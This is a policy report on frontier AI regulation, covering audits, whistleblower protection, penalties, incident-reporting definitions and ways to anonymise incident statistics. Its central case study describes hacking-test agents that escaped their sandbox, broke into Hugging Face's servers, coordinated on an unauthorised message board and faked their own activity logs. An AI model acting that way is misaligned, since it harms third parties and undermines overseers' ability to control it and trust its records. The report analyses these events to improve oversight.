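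A government could copy this system for AI by keeping a list of approved auditors, assigning them to developers at random, paying them from a levy on the industry and having a second team redo a sample of the work. AI audits involve more judgement than reading a pollution meter, so the gain might be smaller. But AI auditors would be at least as tempted to please their clients, because there are so few developers.

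Competent auditors may be harder to find than independent ones. Accounting firms know how to test a company's controls but not how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability. Specialist evaluators know the models but are often paid by the developers to test them. People with both kinds of knowledge are scarce, and the developers hire many of them. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models and advised Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on their report about SB 53, now works at OpenAI.

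The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government-run service might be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. That seems right for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the government already has specialists and secret information. Private auditors are better placed for routine checks of records and controls.

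### Reports by employees

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that Fenmoor left out a biology result. Employees already see the work, so they need no new access, but they need to know that reporting an omission will not end their careers. An employee's report may be mistaken or incomplete, so officials should treat it as a reason to request specific documents, not as a finding.

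SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator at Fenmoor would qualify, but a salesperson who learned that a customer had received a version without safeguards might not, and a contractor who ran the biology test would not. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. California's general whistleblower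 law still protects other employees who report a suspected violation of law to the government, but much of what worries people at an AI company is legal.

New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, although it lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident. The EU extends its general whistleblower directive to violations of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, which makes it the best model of the three for an industry that outsources so much testing.

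### Penalties for false and missing disclosures

California and New York's ban on false or misleading statements also covers statements about how developers manage catastrophic risk and, for large developers, whether they follow their own frameworks. New York exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and California has the same exception.

To qualify for the exception, a developer must have acted both in good faith and reasonably. Suppose Fenmoor publishes a statement that copies of Larkspur 2 cannot reach the model's weights, and someone later finds a way they could. If an outside firm had tested the controls and found no fault, the exception would probably protect Fenmoor. If Fenmoor's managers sincerely believed the statement but nobody had checked it, they acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. If an engineer had warned them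 the week before publication, they have no defence.

This ban deals well with false statements but less well with the other three failures. An omission is a violation only if it makes something Fenmoor published misleading, or if the law required the missing item. A transparency report describes a model at release, and Fenmoor has no general duty to correct it afterwards unless it releases a substantially modified version. Fenmoor also breaks no rule by honestly reporting the result of a weak test, as long as it followed its own framework.

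New York can penalize large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, depending on how serious the violation is. The penalties apply to developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a forbidden statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. The act does not let private parties sue. After a hearing, the state's new office can separately charge a developer $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) for failing to register or to correct false information in its registration.

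These sums are small for the companies concerned. A first penalty would be at most 0.17% of revenue for Fenmoor, which takes in $600 million, and 0.003% for a company with revenue of $30 billion. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $18 million for Fenmoor and $900 million for the larger company. New York's penalties may still matter, because a public finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk could drive away its customers. But the money would hardly deter a developer that expected to gain a few weeks on its rivals.

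The EU also has stronger powers to check disclosures. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Unlike the American states, the EU can legally insist on a new test when it suspects that the old one was weak.

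Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people should use only registered models. Under that rule, a hospital that wanted to buy Larkspur 2 would ask Fenmoor for its registration number, look it up in the public part of the registry and refuse to buy if the model was missing. A cloud company would do the same before hosting it. If the registry could suspend a registration over a false entry, Fenmoor would lose sales every day until it corrected the error, and those lost sales would probably worry it more than $1,000 a day.

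The hospital could tell from the number only that Fenmoor had filed an entry, not whether the entry was accurate. A sudden suspension would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, so the registry should give notice except in an emergency. New York has adopted a small part of the idea, since customers can consult its public list of registered developers, but the act does not require them to.

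### Three federal bills that would let the government block a model

Critics of disclosure argue that even perfect checking is not enough if officials can read about a danger but not act on it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles for governing AI. It finds only partial or vague alignment, because the law provides "disclosure of intent" where the principles require verified compliance. The choice of principles largely determines that result, but the distinction is fair, because a framework describes what a company plans to do.

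In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They asked that the government set those standards and require independent audits. They cited incidents that summer in which models had escaped oversight, and said companies had not been fully open about such incidents involving unreleased models.

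Three bills in Congress would act on this view. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
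| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Power over release | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Every advanced model needs approval before release | The government can block a dangerous model |
| Distinctive feature | Tests before internal use; limits on the pace of development | A full licensing system | No binding federal safety standards |

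The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much the company puts into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight of the work. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft best addresses the problem of internal use, because government evaluators would see a model before it started writing code for its successor.

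Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold over those 18 months.

The MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is attractive when a mistake could be irreversible. But tests still provide little evidence of safety, so an official would have to either approve models on doubtful evidence or approve very few. The revised FRONTIER Act leaves more room for judgement, but without federal standards, two verifiers could both follow the rules and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

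### The case for a lighter regime

Supporters of lighter rules can argue that heavier ones are hard to administer. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a requirement to pass government assessment is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If the agency could assess four models a year and companies released twelve, it would have to delay eight or let them through unassessed. Delays would also make defenders wait longer for models that find software flaws, without slowing foreign developers or thieves.

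Light rules have also been easier to pass, as the fates of SB 1047 and SB 53 suggest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks, which the leading companies were already doing. Passing a modest law also produces more evidence than failing to pass an ambitious one. But this argument has weakened since the summer's incidents, now that three bills with blocking powers are before Congress.

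Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer independent verifiers to fixed rules or disclosure alone. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He favours "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition rewards accuracy when mistakes soon come to light, but a verifier that wrongly passed a model capable of helping to cause a pandemic might look excellent for years. In the meantime, developers would prefer the quickest and most lenient verifiers. The market would therefore need the kind of assignment and rechecking that worked in Gujarat.

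A light federal law could also leave the government with less power than it has now. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which Politico published in October, is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

The practical objections to licensing are good reasons not to require official approval for every release. They are much weaker objections to giving government testers a legal right of access to models before internal use and a narrow power to halt a model in an emergency. Both would require CAISI only to show that a particular model was dangerous, not to certify that a model was safe.

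## Reporting safety incidents to regulators

Officials can halt a dangerous model in an emergency only if they hear about it in time. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers of any size to report "critical safety incidents", but the states define the term so narrowly that the best-known AI accident of 2026 may not qualify. The EU's definition is wider, though lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that are being tested.

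### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The New York State Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly both adopted California's definition, which covers four kinds of event.

| Kind | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from that risk |
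| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | None, but the model's conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The injury requirement excludes some very serious events. If a foreign government stole the weights of Larkspur 2, Fenmoor would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt as a result, by which time the thieves might have had the model for months.

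It is unclear how much harm the catastrophe provision requires. The more natural reading is that the harm itself must reach the scale of a catastrophic risk, which is over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. But a court could decide that smaller harm counts if it came from a danger that might have caused harm on that scale. Stolen data could count towards the $1 billion because "property" includes intangible property, but New York excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares.

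California's whistleblower provisions, reproduced by FindLaw, use a broader definition that includes models below the frontier threshold and thefts of model weights that damage only property. This probably means the law protects more employees, but it does not change what developers have to report.

### What a report contains and when it is due

The reporting channel in each state must ask for four items:

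1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer could answer all four in a paragraph. None of the laws requires it to identify the model's version, say whether the danger is continuing or list the people affected. The developer may amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

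| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
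| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The "reasonable belief" test stops a developer from delaying its report for a month while it reaches a formal conclusion. California's law, as Counsel Stack describes it, does not define discovery, so a developer there could argue that it discovered an incident only when its investigation ended. New York and Illinois will get faster reports, but more of them will be wrong or incomplete.

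All three states also require a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of finding that a critical safety incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone. The drafting is flawed because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only after it has injured someone. If Fenmoor lost control of a model that was about to shut down a hospital's ventilators, the 24-hour rule would not apply until a patient was hurt, unless the model had also deceived Fenmoor in the way the deception provision describes. This matters because the rule exists for companies that would not report such dangers voluntarily.

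The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice allows two days for infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured. Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

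### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and act on their own, got out of the isolated test environment and looked for solutions elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

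According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 10 and 13 July. They also obtained passwords or similar credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

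METR, a non-profit that studies AI risk, investigated with Redwood Research, another research group. They found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board that agents had set up without permission, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 700 of them joined the attack, and some agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The statute's provisions on weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and nobody has reported one from the attack. Those provisions therefore don't apply, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of the agents.

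The catastrophe provision comes closer to covering the incident, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes both carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. But no public account puts the damage near $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report under this provision only if a court accepted the broader reading and found that the attack could foreseeably have caused damage on that scale.

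That leaves deception, which has several elements:

- **A frontier model.** OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It has not published the training compute, but the model very likely exceeded 10^26 operations. The definition covers unreleased models.
- **Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring.** Breaking through a control is not necessarily deceptive. Faking a log is much better evidence of deception, although OpenAI could argue that the agents did it to pass the test and not to avoid being watched.
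- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exception is narrower than that. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of assigned targets, whereas the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI could reply that a test of hacking with the safeguards off invites a model to evade controls, but the exception probably does not apply.
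- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It also says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. The law does not specify what the risk must have increased from, so this is the hardest element to judge.

There is therefore a reasonable but not conclusive argument that OpenAI had to report the incident. California officials disagreed with it, and Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood published their findings 16 days later, including the one about faked logs, so the office has good reason to reconsider. California's attorney general has announced his own investigation.

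If the incident was reportable, the deadline depends on when OpenAI discovered it. An internal team had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access as early as late May. The deadline could run from any of three later dates. New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force, but the last column shows when a report would have been due under it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | 15-day deadline | 72-hour deadline |
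|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Unusual activity on the network came from agents in a hacking evaluation | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July | Someone or something had taken over an internal system with administrator powers | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July | The agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

Measured from the last of these dates, OpenAI was faster than either rule required, since it told the public within a day. Measured from the first, a 72-hour report would have reached officials before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI's on-call staff decided on 27 June that they did not need to stop the evaluation. The company says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. The statutes do not settle whether a company has "discovered" something that one team has seen but its leaders have not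 understood. Regulators should count the knowledge of any employee responsible for safety or security as the company's knowledge, or companies will benefit from poor internal communication.

### Wider definitions and near misses

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and that none of the incidents triggered SB 53. The public knows about them mainly because the companies chose to disclose them. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law.

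The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered more. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of weights, and a critical failure of controls. These events counted if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

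Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that AB 1, the California bill that would place auditors inside AI companies, would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The lower threshold alone would not have covered an attack that injured nobody, but a more important provision would require developers to disclose loss-of-control incidents of this kind.

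A still wider rule would cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended a system for reporting adverse events. An example from aviation shows why one might help. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

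The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and sends out alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration normally does not fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The number of reports is a poor measure of how often errors happen, because people choose whether to report, but the reports help find hazards nobody had thought to look for.

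Reporting rules can prompt many unnecessary calls to regulators, as happened in data protection. In May 2018, new European rules gave organisations 72 hours to report many breaches of personal data and allowed large fines. By September, Britain's regulator was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. James Dipple-Johnstone, its deputy commissioner, said roughly a third of callers decided, after talking to his staff, that their breach did not need reporting. Handling minor breaches, such as misdirected emails, leaves staff less time for serious ones, such as data theft.

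This objection is weaker for frontier AI because so few companies would be reporting. If ten developers each sent one report a week, a regulator would receive 520 a year, about as many as the British office was getting in a week. But the rule would have to require one report per event, not one per agent, or OpenAI might have filed 1,200 reports about one message board.

The deadline could also depend on how far the event went. For Fenmoor, a workable scheme might be:

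| Event | Report |
|---|---|
| A copy of Larkspur 2 tries to reach a blocked website and fails | A count in the quarterly summary of internal-use risks |
| A copy gets forbidden internet access but enters no outside system | A short report within 15 days |
| A copy enters another company's system or fakes its logs, or someone steals the weights | A report within 72 hours |

Fear of liability is harder to deal with. A company's lawyers may worry that a frank report will become evidence in a lawsuit, and the easiest way to avoid writing one is to investigate less thoroughly. The states exempt incident reports from public-records laws, but this does not keep the reports out of enforcement cases. A 2022 federal law that requires companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure goes further by barring courts from admitting those reports as evidence. AI laws could do the same while leaving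 the underlying logs available to courts, so that a company could not hide a fact by putting it in a report.

Legislators could also protect companies from penalties for near misses they report promptly, as aviation rules do for pilots. The protection would not cover harm to outsiders. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had a reason to report the forbidden internet access in May but no immunity for the attack in July. An earlier report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own responders saw warning signs and let the tests continue, but an official could at least have asked them why they did so.

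### What a regulator does with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a developer and may review reports from members of the public. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's office will have similar powers and must consider sending reports to the attorney general. The laws give little detail on what a review involves. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

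Triage means deciding which reports need action first. An official should begin by finding out whether the model is still active and whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, because the answers determine whom to call that day. The amount of harm so far is a less useful guide, since a theft of weights that has hurt nobody may be more urgent than an accident that is over.

Regulators would then need to ask follow-up questions, since the initial report can be so short. For the Hugging Face attack, an official might have asked which other companies' systems the agents had entered, who had seen the warning signs in May, and how OpenAI could rely on its logs if agents had faked some of them. METR and Redwood could not answer all of these questions. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, and that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how effective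 OpenAI's safeguards or response had been. The states' reporting provisions don't expressly give regulators a right to answers, so a company that refused might face only the general powers of the attorney general.

The last step is for the regulator to warn possible victims and other developers, which none of the three laws requires. This is a strange omission, since such warnings provide much of the benefit of aviation reporting. A warning need not name the company or explain the method. After 27 June, for example, a regulator could have told every frontier developer that agents in hacking tests had communicated without permission and reached the internet, and asked them to check their own logs. From 16 to 20 July, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack and OpenAI had evidence of agents out of control. A regulator with reports from both might have connected the two sooner.

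### California's filings and the planned EU investigations

No incident filing under SB 53 is publicly known, but there may be some, because the state accepts confidential reports through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee and wrote AB 1, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first annual totals, due on 1 January 2027, may help clarify this.

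The European Commission's AI Office has gone further, sending OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents, which were the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

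The AI Act may not apply. Lawyers dispute its reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), and OpenAI could argue that an unreleased research model was never on the EU market. The Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, because agents running it copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Timing also complicates enforcement, since the reporting duties already applied in July but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The Commission may find it easier to penalise a poor answer to its questions than the attack itself.

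## Publishing aggregated reports without exposing companies

California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so the public will learn what the reports contain mainly from annual summaries that combine the incidents and omit company names. Preventing readers from working out the names is much harder than removing them, because so few companies build frontier models.

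### What the annual reports must contain

Counsel Stack gives the California requirements, and the New York State Legislature's bill gives New York's.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| First report due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Contents | Anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since its last report | The same for incidents the new office has reviewed; anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety; any recommended changes to the act; other relevant developments |
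| What it must leave out | Anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law forbids the office to release | The same |
| Who receives it | The legislature and the governor | The governor; the majority and minority leaders of both houses; the chair and ranking member of one technology committee in each house |

Neither law defines "anonymized" or says how many companies a figure must combine. Neither expressly requires the regulator to publish the report, although California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) normally posts such documents on its *Reports to the Legislature* page.

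California does not appear to have published its first report by early December 2026. In August, the state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing.

State officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. If they took the same view of the year's other incidents, the first report could show a total of zero. A legislator could not tell from that total whether nothing serious had happened, companies had failed to report, or the definition had excluded serious incidents. It would help if the office also published how many reports it received and how many it judged to fall below the threshold.

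The National Law Review notes that California's attorney general will also begin issuing anonymised annual reports based on whistleblower disclosures. Anonymity matters more in these reports because the person at risk is an employee. If one report mentioned a complaint about a missing biology test, Fenmoor's managers might quickly guess which of their evaluators had made it.

### How readers could identify a company

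Suppose only Fenmoor and one rival report incidents in 2028, and the state publishes a total of seven. Fenmoor knows that four were its own, so the rival had three, and the rival can work out Fenmoor's count the same way. With three companies, none can work out another's count alone, but two that share their counts can work out the third's. Outsiders can do this subtraction too if a company publishes its own count, for instance in a system card. Anyone can also use New York's public list of registered developers to see which large companies might be behind a figure.

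News coverage is a bigger problem for rare events. If a report mentioned agents that broke into an outside company's servers during a hacking test, most readers would think of OpenAI. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is one of many articles that name the company. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), from the Associated Press, covers the summer's events, including incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta.

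Identifying an unnamed company by matching a report entry to an old news story does little harm if the entry contains only what newspapers have already printed. The harm comes from new details the regulator adds, such as that the developer had ignored two earlier warnings.

Readers could also identify companies by comparing the states' reports. If California counted five incidents in 2028 and New York four, the extra one might well involve an unreleased model that New York's act did not cover because its developer ran it only in other states, which would leave few possible developers. The different deadlines could also reveal roughly when an incident was discovered. If Fenmoor discovered an incident on 20 December, its report would be due in New York on 23 December but in California on 4 January, so the incident might appear in one state's next annual report and not the other's. The two offices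 could prevent some of these disclosures by agreeing to use the same categories and the same rule for assigning an incident to a year.

Covering more companies would help more than widening the definition of an incident. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Senator Wiener now wants to lower the threshold that decides which companies must report. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement, recommends expanding incident reporting after "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from testing environments. That expansion would produce larger totals, but from mostly the same companies, so the subtraction would still work.

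### Hiding small numbers

Statistical agencies have long had to publish figures about industries with few firms. As a precaution, they often withhold any figure based on data from too few firms.

Suppose California has widened its definition and four companies, including Fenmoor, report 19 incidents in 2028. The regulator sorts them by type and by whether they were associated with internal use, which every report has to state. Its private working table shows, in brackets, how many companies contributed to each figure.

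| Type of incident | Internal use | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model left its test environment | 8 (4) | 3 (3) | 11 (4) |
| Model deceived its developer | 4 (3) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) |
| Someone stole model weights | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 2 (2) |
| Total | 13 (4) | 6 (4) | 19 (4) |

If the regulator hides every figure that comes from fewer than three companies, four numbers disappear from the published version.

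| Type of incident | Internal use | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model left its test environment | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Model deceived its developer | 4 | Hidden | 6 |
| Someone stole model weights | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Total | 13 | 6 | 19 |

Anyone with a pencil can get all four back:

- deceptions outside internal use: 6 − 4 = 2
- thefts linked to internal use: 13 − 8 − 4 = 1
- other thefts: 6 − 3 − 2 = 1
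- all thefts: 19 − 11 − 6 = 2

Because readers can work out hidden numbers by subtracting the published ones from the totals, the regulator also has to hide some numbers that would be safe on their own, or merge categories. Here it could combine the last two types into "deception or theft", with 5 incidents linked to internal use and 3 others. If the theft outside internal use happened at a different company from the two with deceptions, every published figure would then come from at least three companies, and readers could no longer separate the thefts from the deceptions by subtraction.

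Readers of the merged version could not tell that any model weights had been stolen, though the two thefts are probably the most important fact in the table.

The merged table still reveals some information about individual companies. Readers who know the rule can work out that the figure of 3 comes from exactly three companies with one incident each, since at least three must have contributed. Fenmoor reported one of these incidents, so it can conclude that exactly two of its three rivals had a deception or a theft outside internal use that year. A higher minimum number of companies would prevent this, but with four companies in the table it would also remove most of the numbers.

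### Adding random noise

Another approach is to publish every figure but alter each one slightly. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one item in the data. The regulator usually meets this limit by adding a random number, called noise, to the true count. The noise is as likely to be negative as positive, and is more likely to be small than large.

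A privacy parameter, written ε (epsilon), sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing the protected item may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so a reader who sees the published figure can become somewhat more confident that a particular incident took place, but not much more. For the usual kind of noise, known as Laplace noise,

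standard deviation = √2 × k / ε

where k is the most that the protected item could change the count.

If the regulator wants to hide whether any single incident happened, k is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. If the true count were 4, the published count would be between 2 and 6 about 86% of the time, so legislators would still get a rough idea of the number.

But Fenmoor cares more about hiding whether it had any incidents than about hiding a single one. If a company may have up to five incidents, k is 5 and the standard deviation rises to about 7. A true count of 4 could easily appear as anything from −11 to 19, and would come out below zero about 22% of the time, so the legislature could not tell a quiet year from an alarming one. Raising ε to 5 would bring the standard deviation back down to 1.4, but Fenmoor's incidents could then change the probability of a result by a factor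 of nearly 150, which is hardly any protection.

Noise also gives less protection if a regulator publishes the same count in several documents with fresh noise each time, because readers could average the versions and get close to the true count. California and New York would have a similar problem, since many of the same incidents would be in both states' reports.

Differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures, works well for large populations. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, and the noise would hardly matter in a count of 100,000 people. The method is unsuitable for counting a few incidents at a few companies, because the same noise could greatly distort the result. If exact figures are too revealing, a regulator would do better to publish a range such as "1 to 5", which is less precise but still accurate.

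### Longer periods, delays and case studies

Regulators can also combine incidents over several years. If companies report about four a year, a three-year total would be about 12, and more companies would probably have contributed to it. The periods must not overlap, because subtracting a 2027–2029 total from a 2028–2030 total would give the difference between the 2027 and 2030 figures, and anyone who knew one of those figures could work out the other. The bigger drawback is the wait, since a three-year trend in AI incidents would mostly describe models that nobody uses any more.

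Delaying publication can make identification less harmful, although it does not by itself conceal the company. By 2029 Fenmoor would have repaired the fault that an attacker could have exploited in 2027, and investors would care less about it. The regulator could therefore publish only a total on time and a fuller breakdown two years later. Delay is best suited to security details. It works poorly for dangers that other developers could be facing now, so the regulator should warn those developers privately in the meantime.

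A short account of one incident can be more useful than any table, since a count does not explain what went wrong. NASA's aviation reporting system publishes anonymised extracts from pilots' reports, and an AI regulator could do the same. A note based on the Hugging Face attack might read:

> During a test of hacking ability, copies of a model found a way to send each other messages and reached the internet. Staff saw unusual activity but let the test continue. Developers should stop a test when a model gains access it was not meant to have.

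The note leaves out the date, the victim, the number of agents and the model. These omissions would protect nobody here, because the public already knows the story. But if OpenAI had stopped the test in May, when one of its teams first saw the forbidden internet access, there would have been no attack and probably no news coverage. Other developers could then have learned nearly as much from the same few sentences, without being able to tell that they described OpenAI. Case studies are therefore most valuable for near misses, which neither state's definition generally covers at present.

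New York's law lets its office report any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety. California's reporting clause mentions only information about critical safety incidents, so California's office could write anonymised accounts of those incidents but would have less material than New York's.

### The UK's report on capability trends

A government can aggregate the results of capability tests as well as incident reports. The best example is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government published in December 2025. It brings together two years of tests in areas such as hacking, biology, chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards. One of its main findings is that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

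Before its first Frontier AI Trends Report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says AISI published the report to "cut through hype and misinformation". The report covers more than 30 models and presents aggregated results to illustrate general trends, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), an article by the technology trade association techUK. The report apparently doesn't name the models.

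Aggregation loses much less useful information here than it does with incidents, because there are more than 30 models to combine and, for many purposes, readers need the trend. A legislator deciding whether a law can wait two years needs to know how fast hacking ability is growing, not which company had the best model in a given month.

Even so, readers can sometimes identify a company from a trend report. If a chart shows the best score to date and the line jumps in a particular month, they can look up which company released a model that month. Identifying the company matters less here than it would for an incident, because anyone can buy access to a released model and test it. A trend also hides differences between companies. If nine developers strengthened their safeguards and one removed them, the average might still improve, and the public would not learn about the exception.

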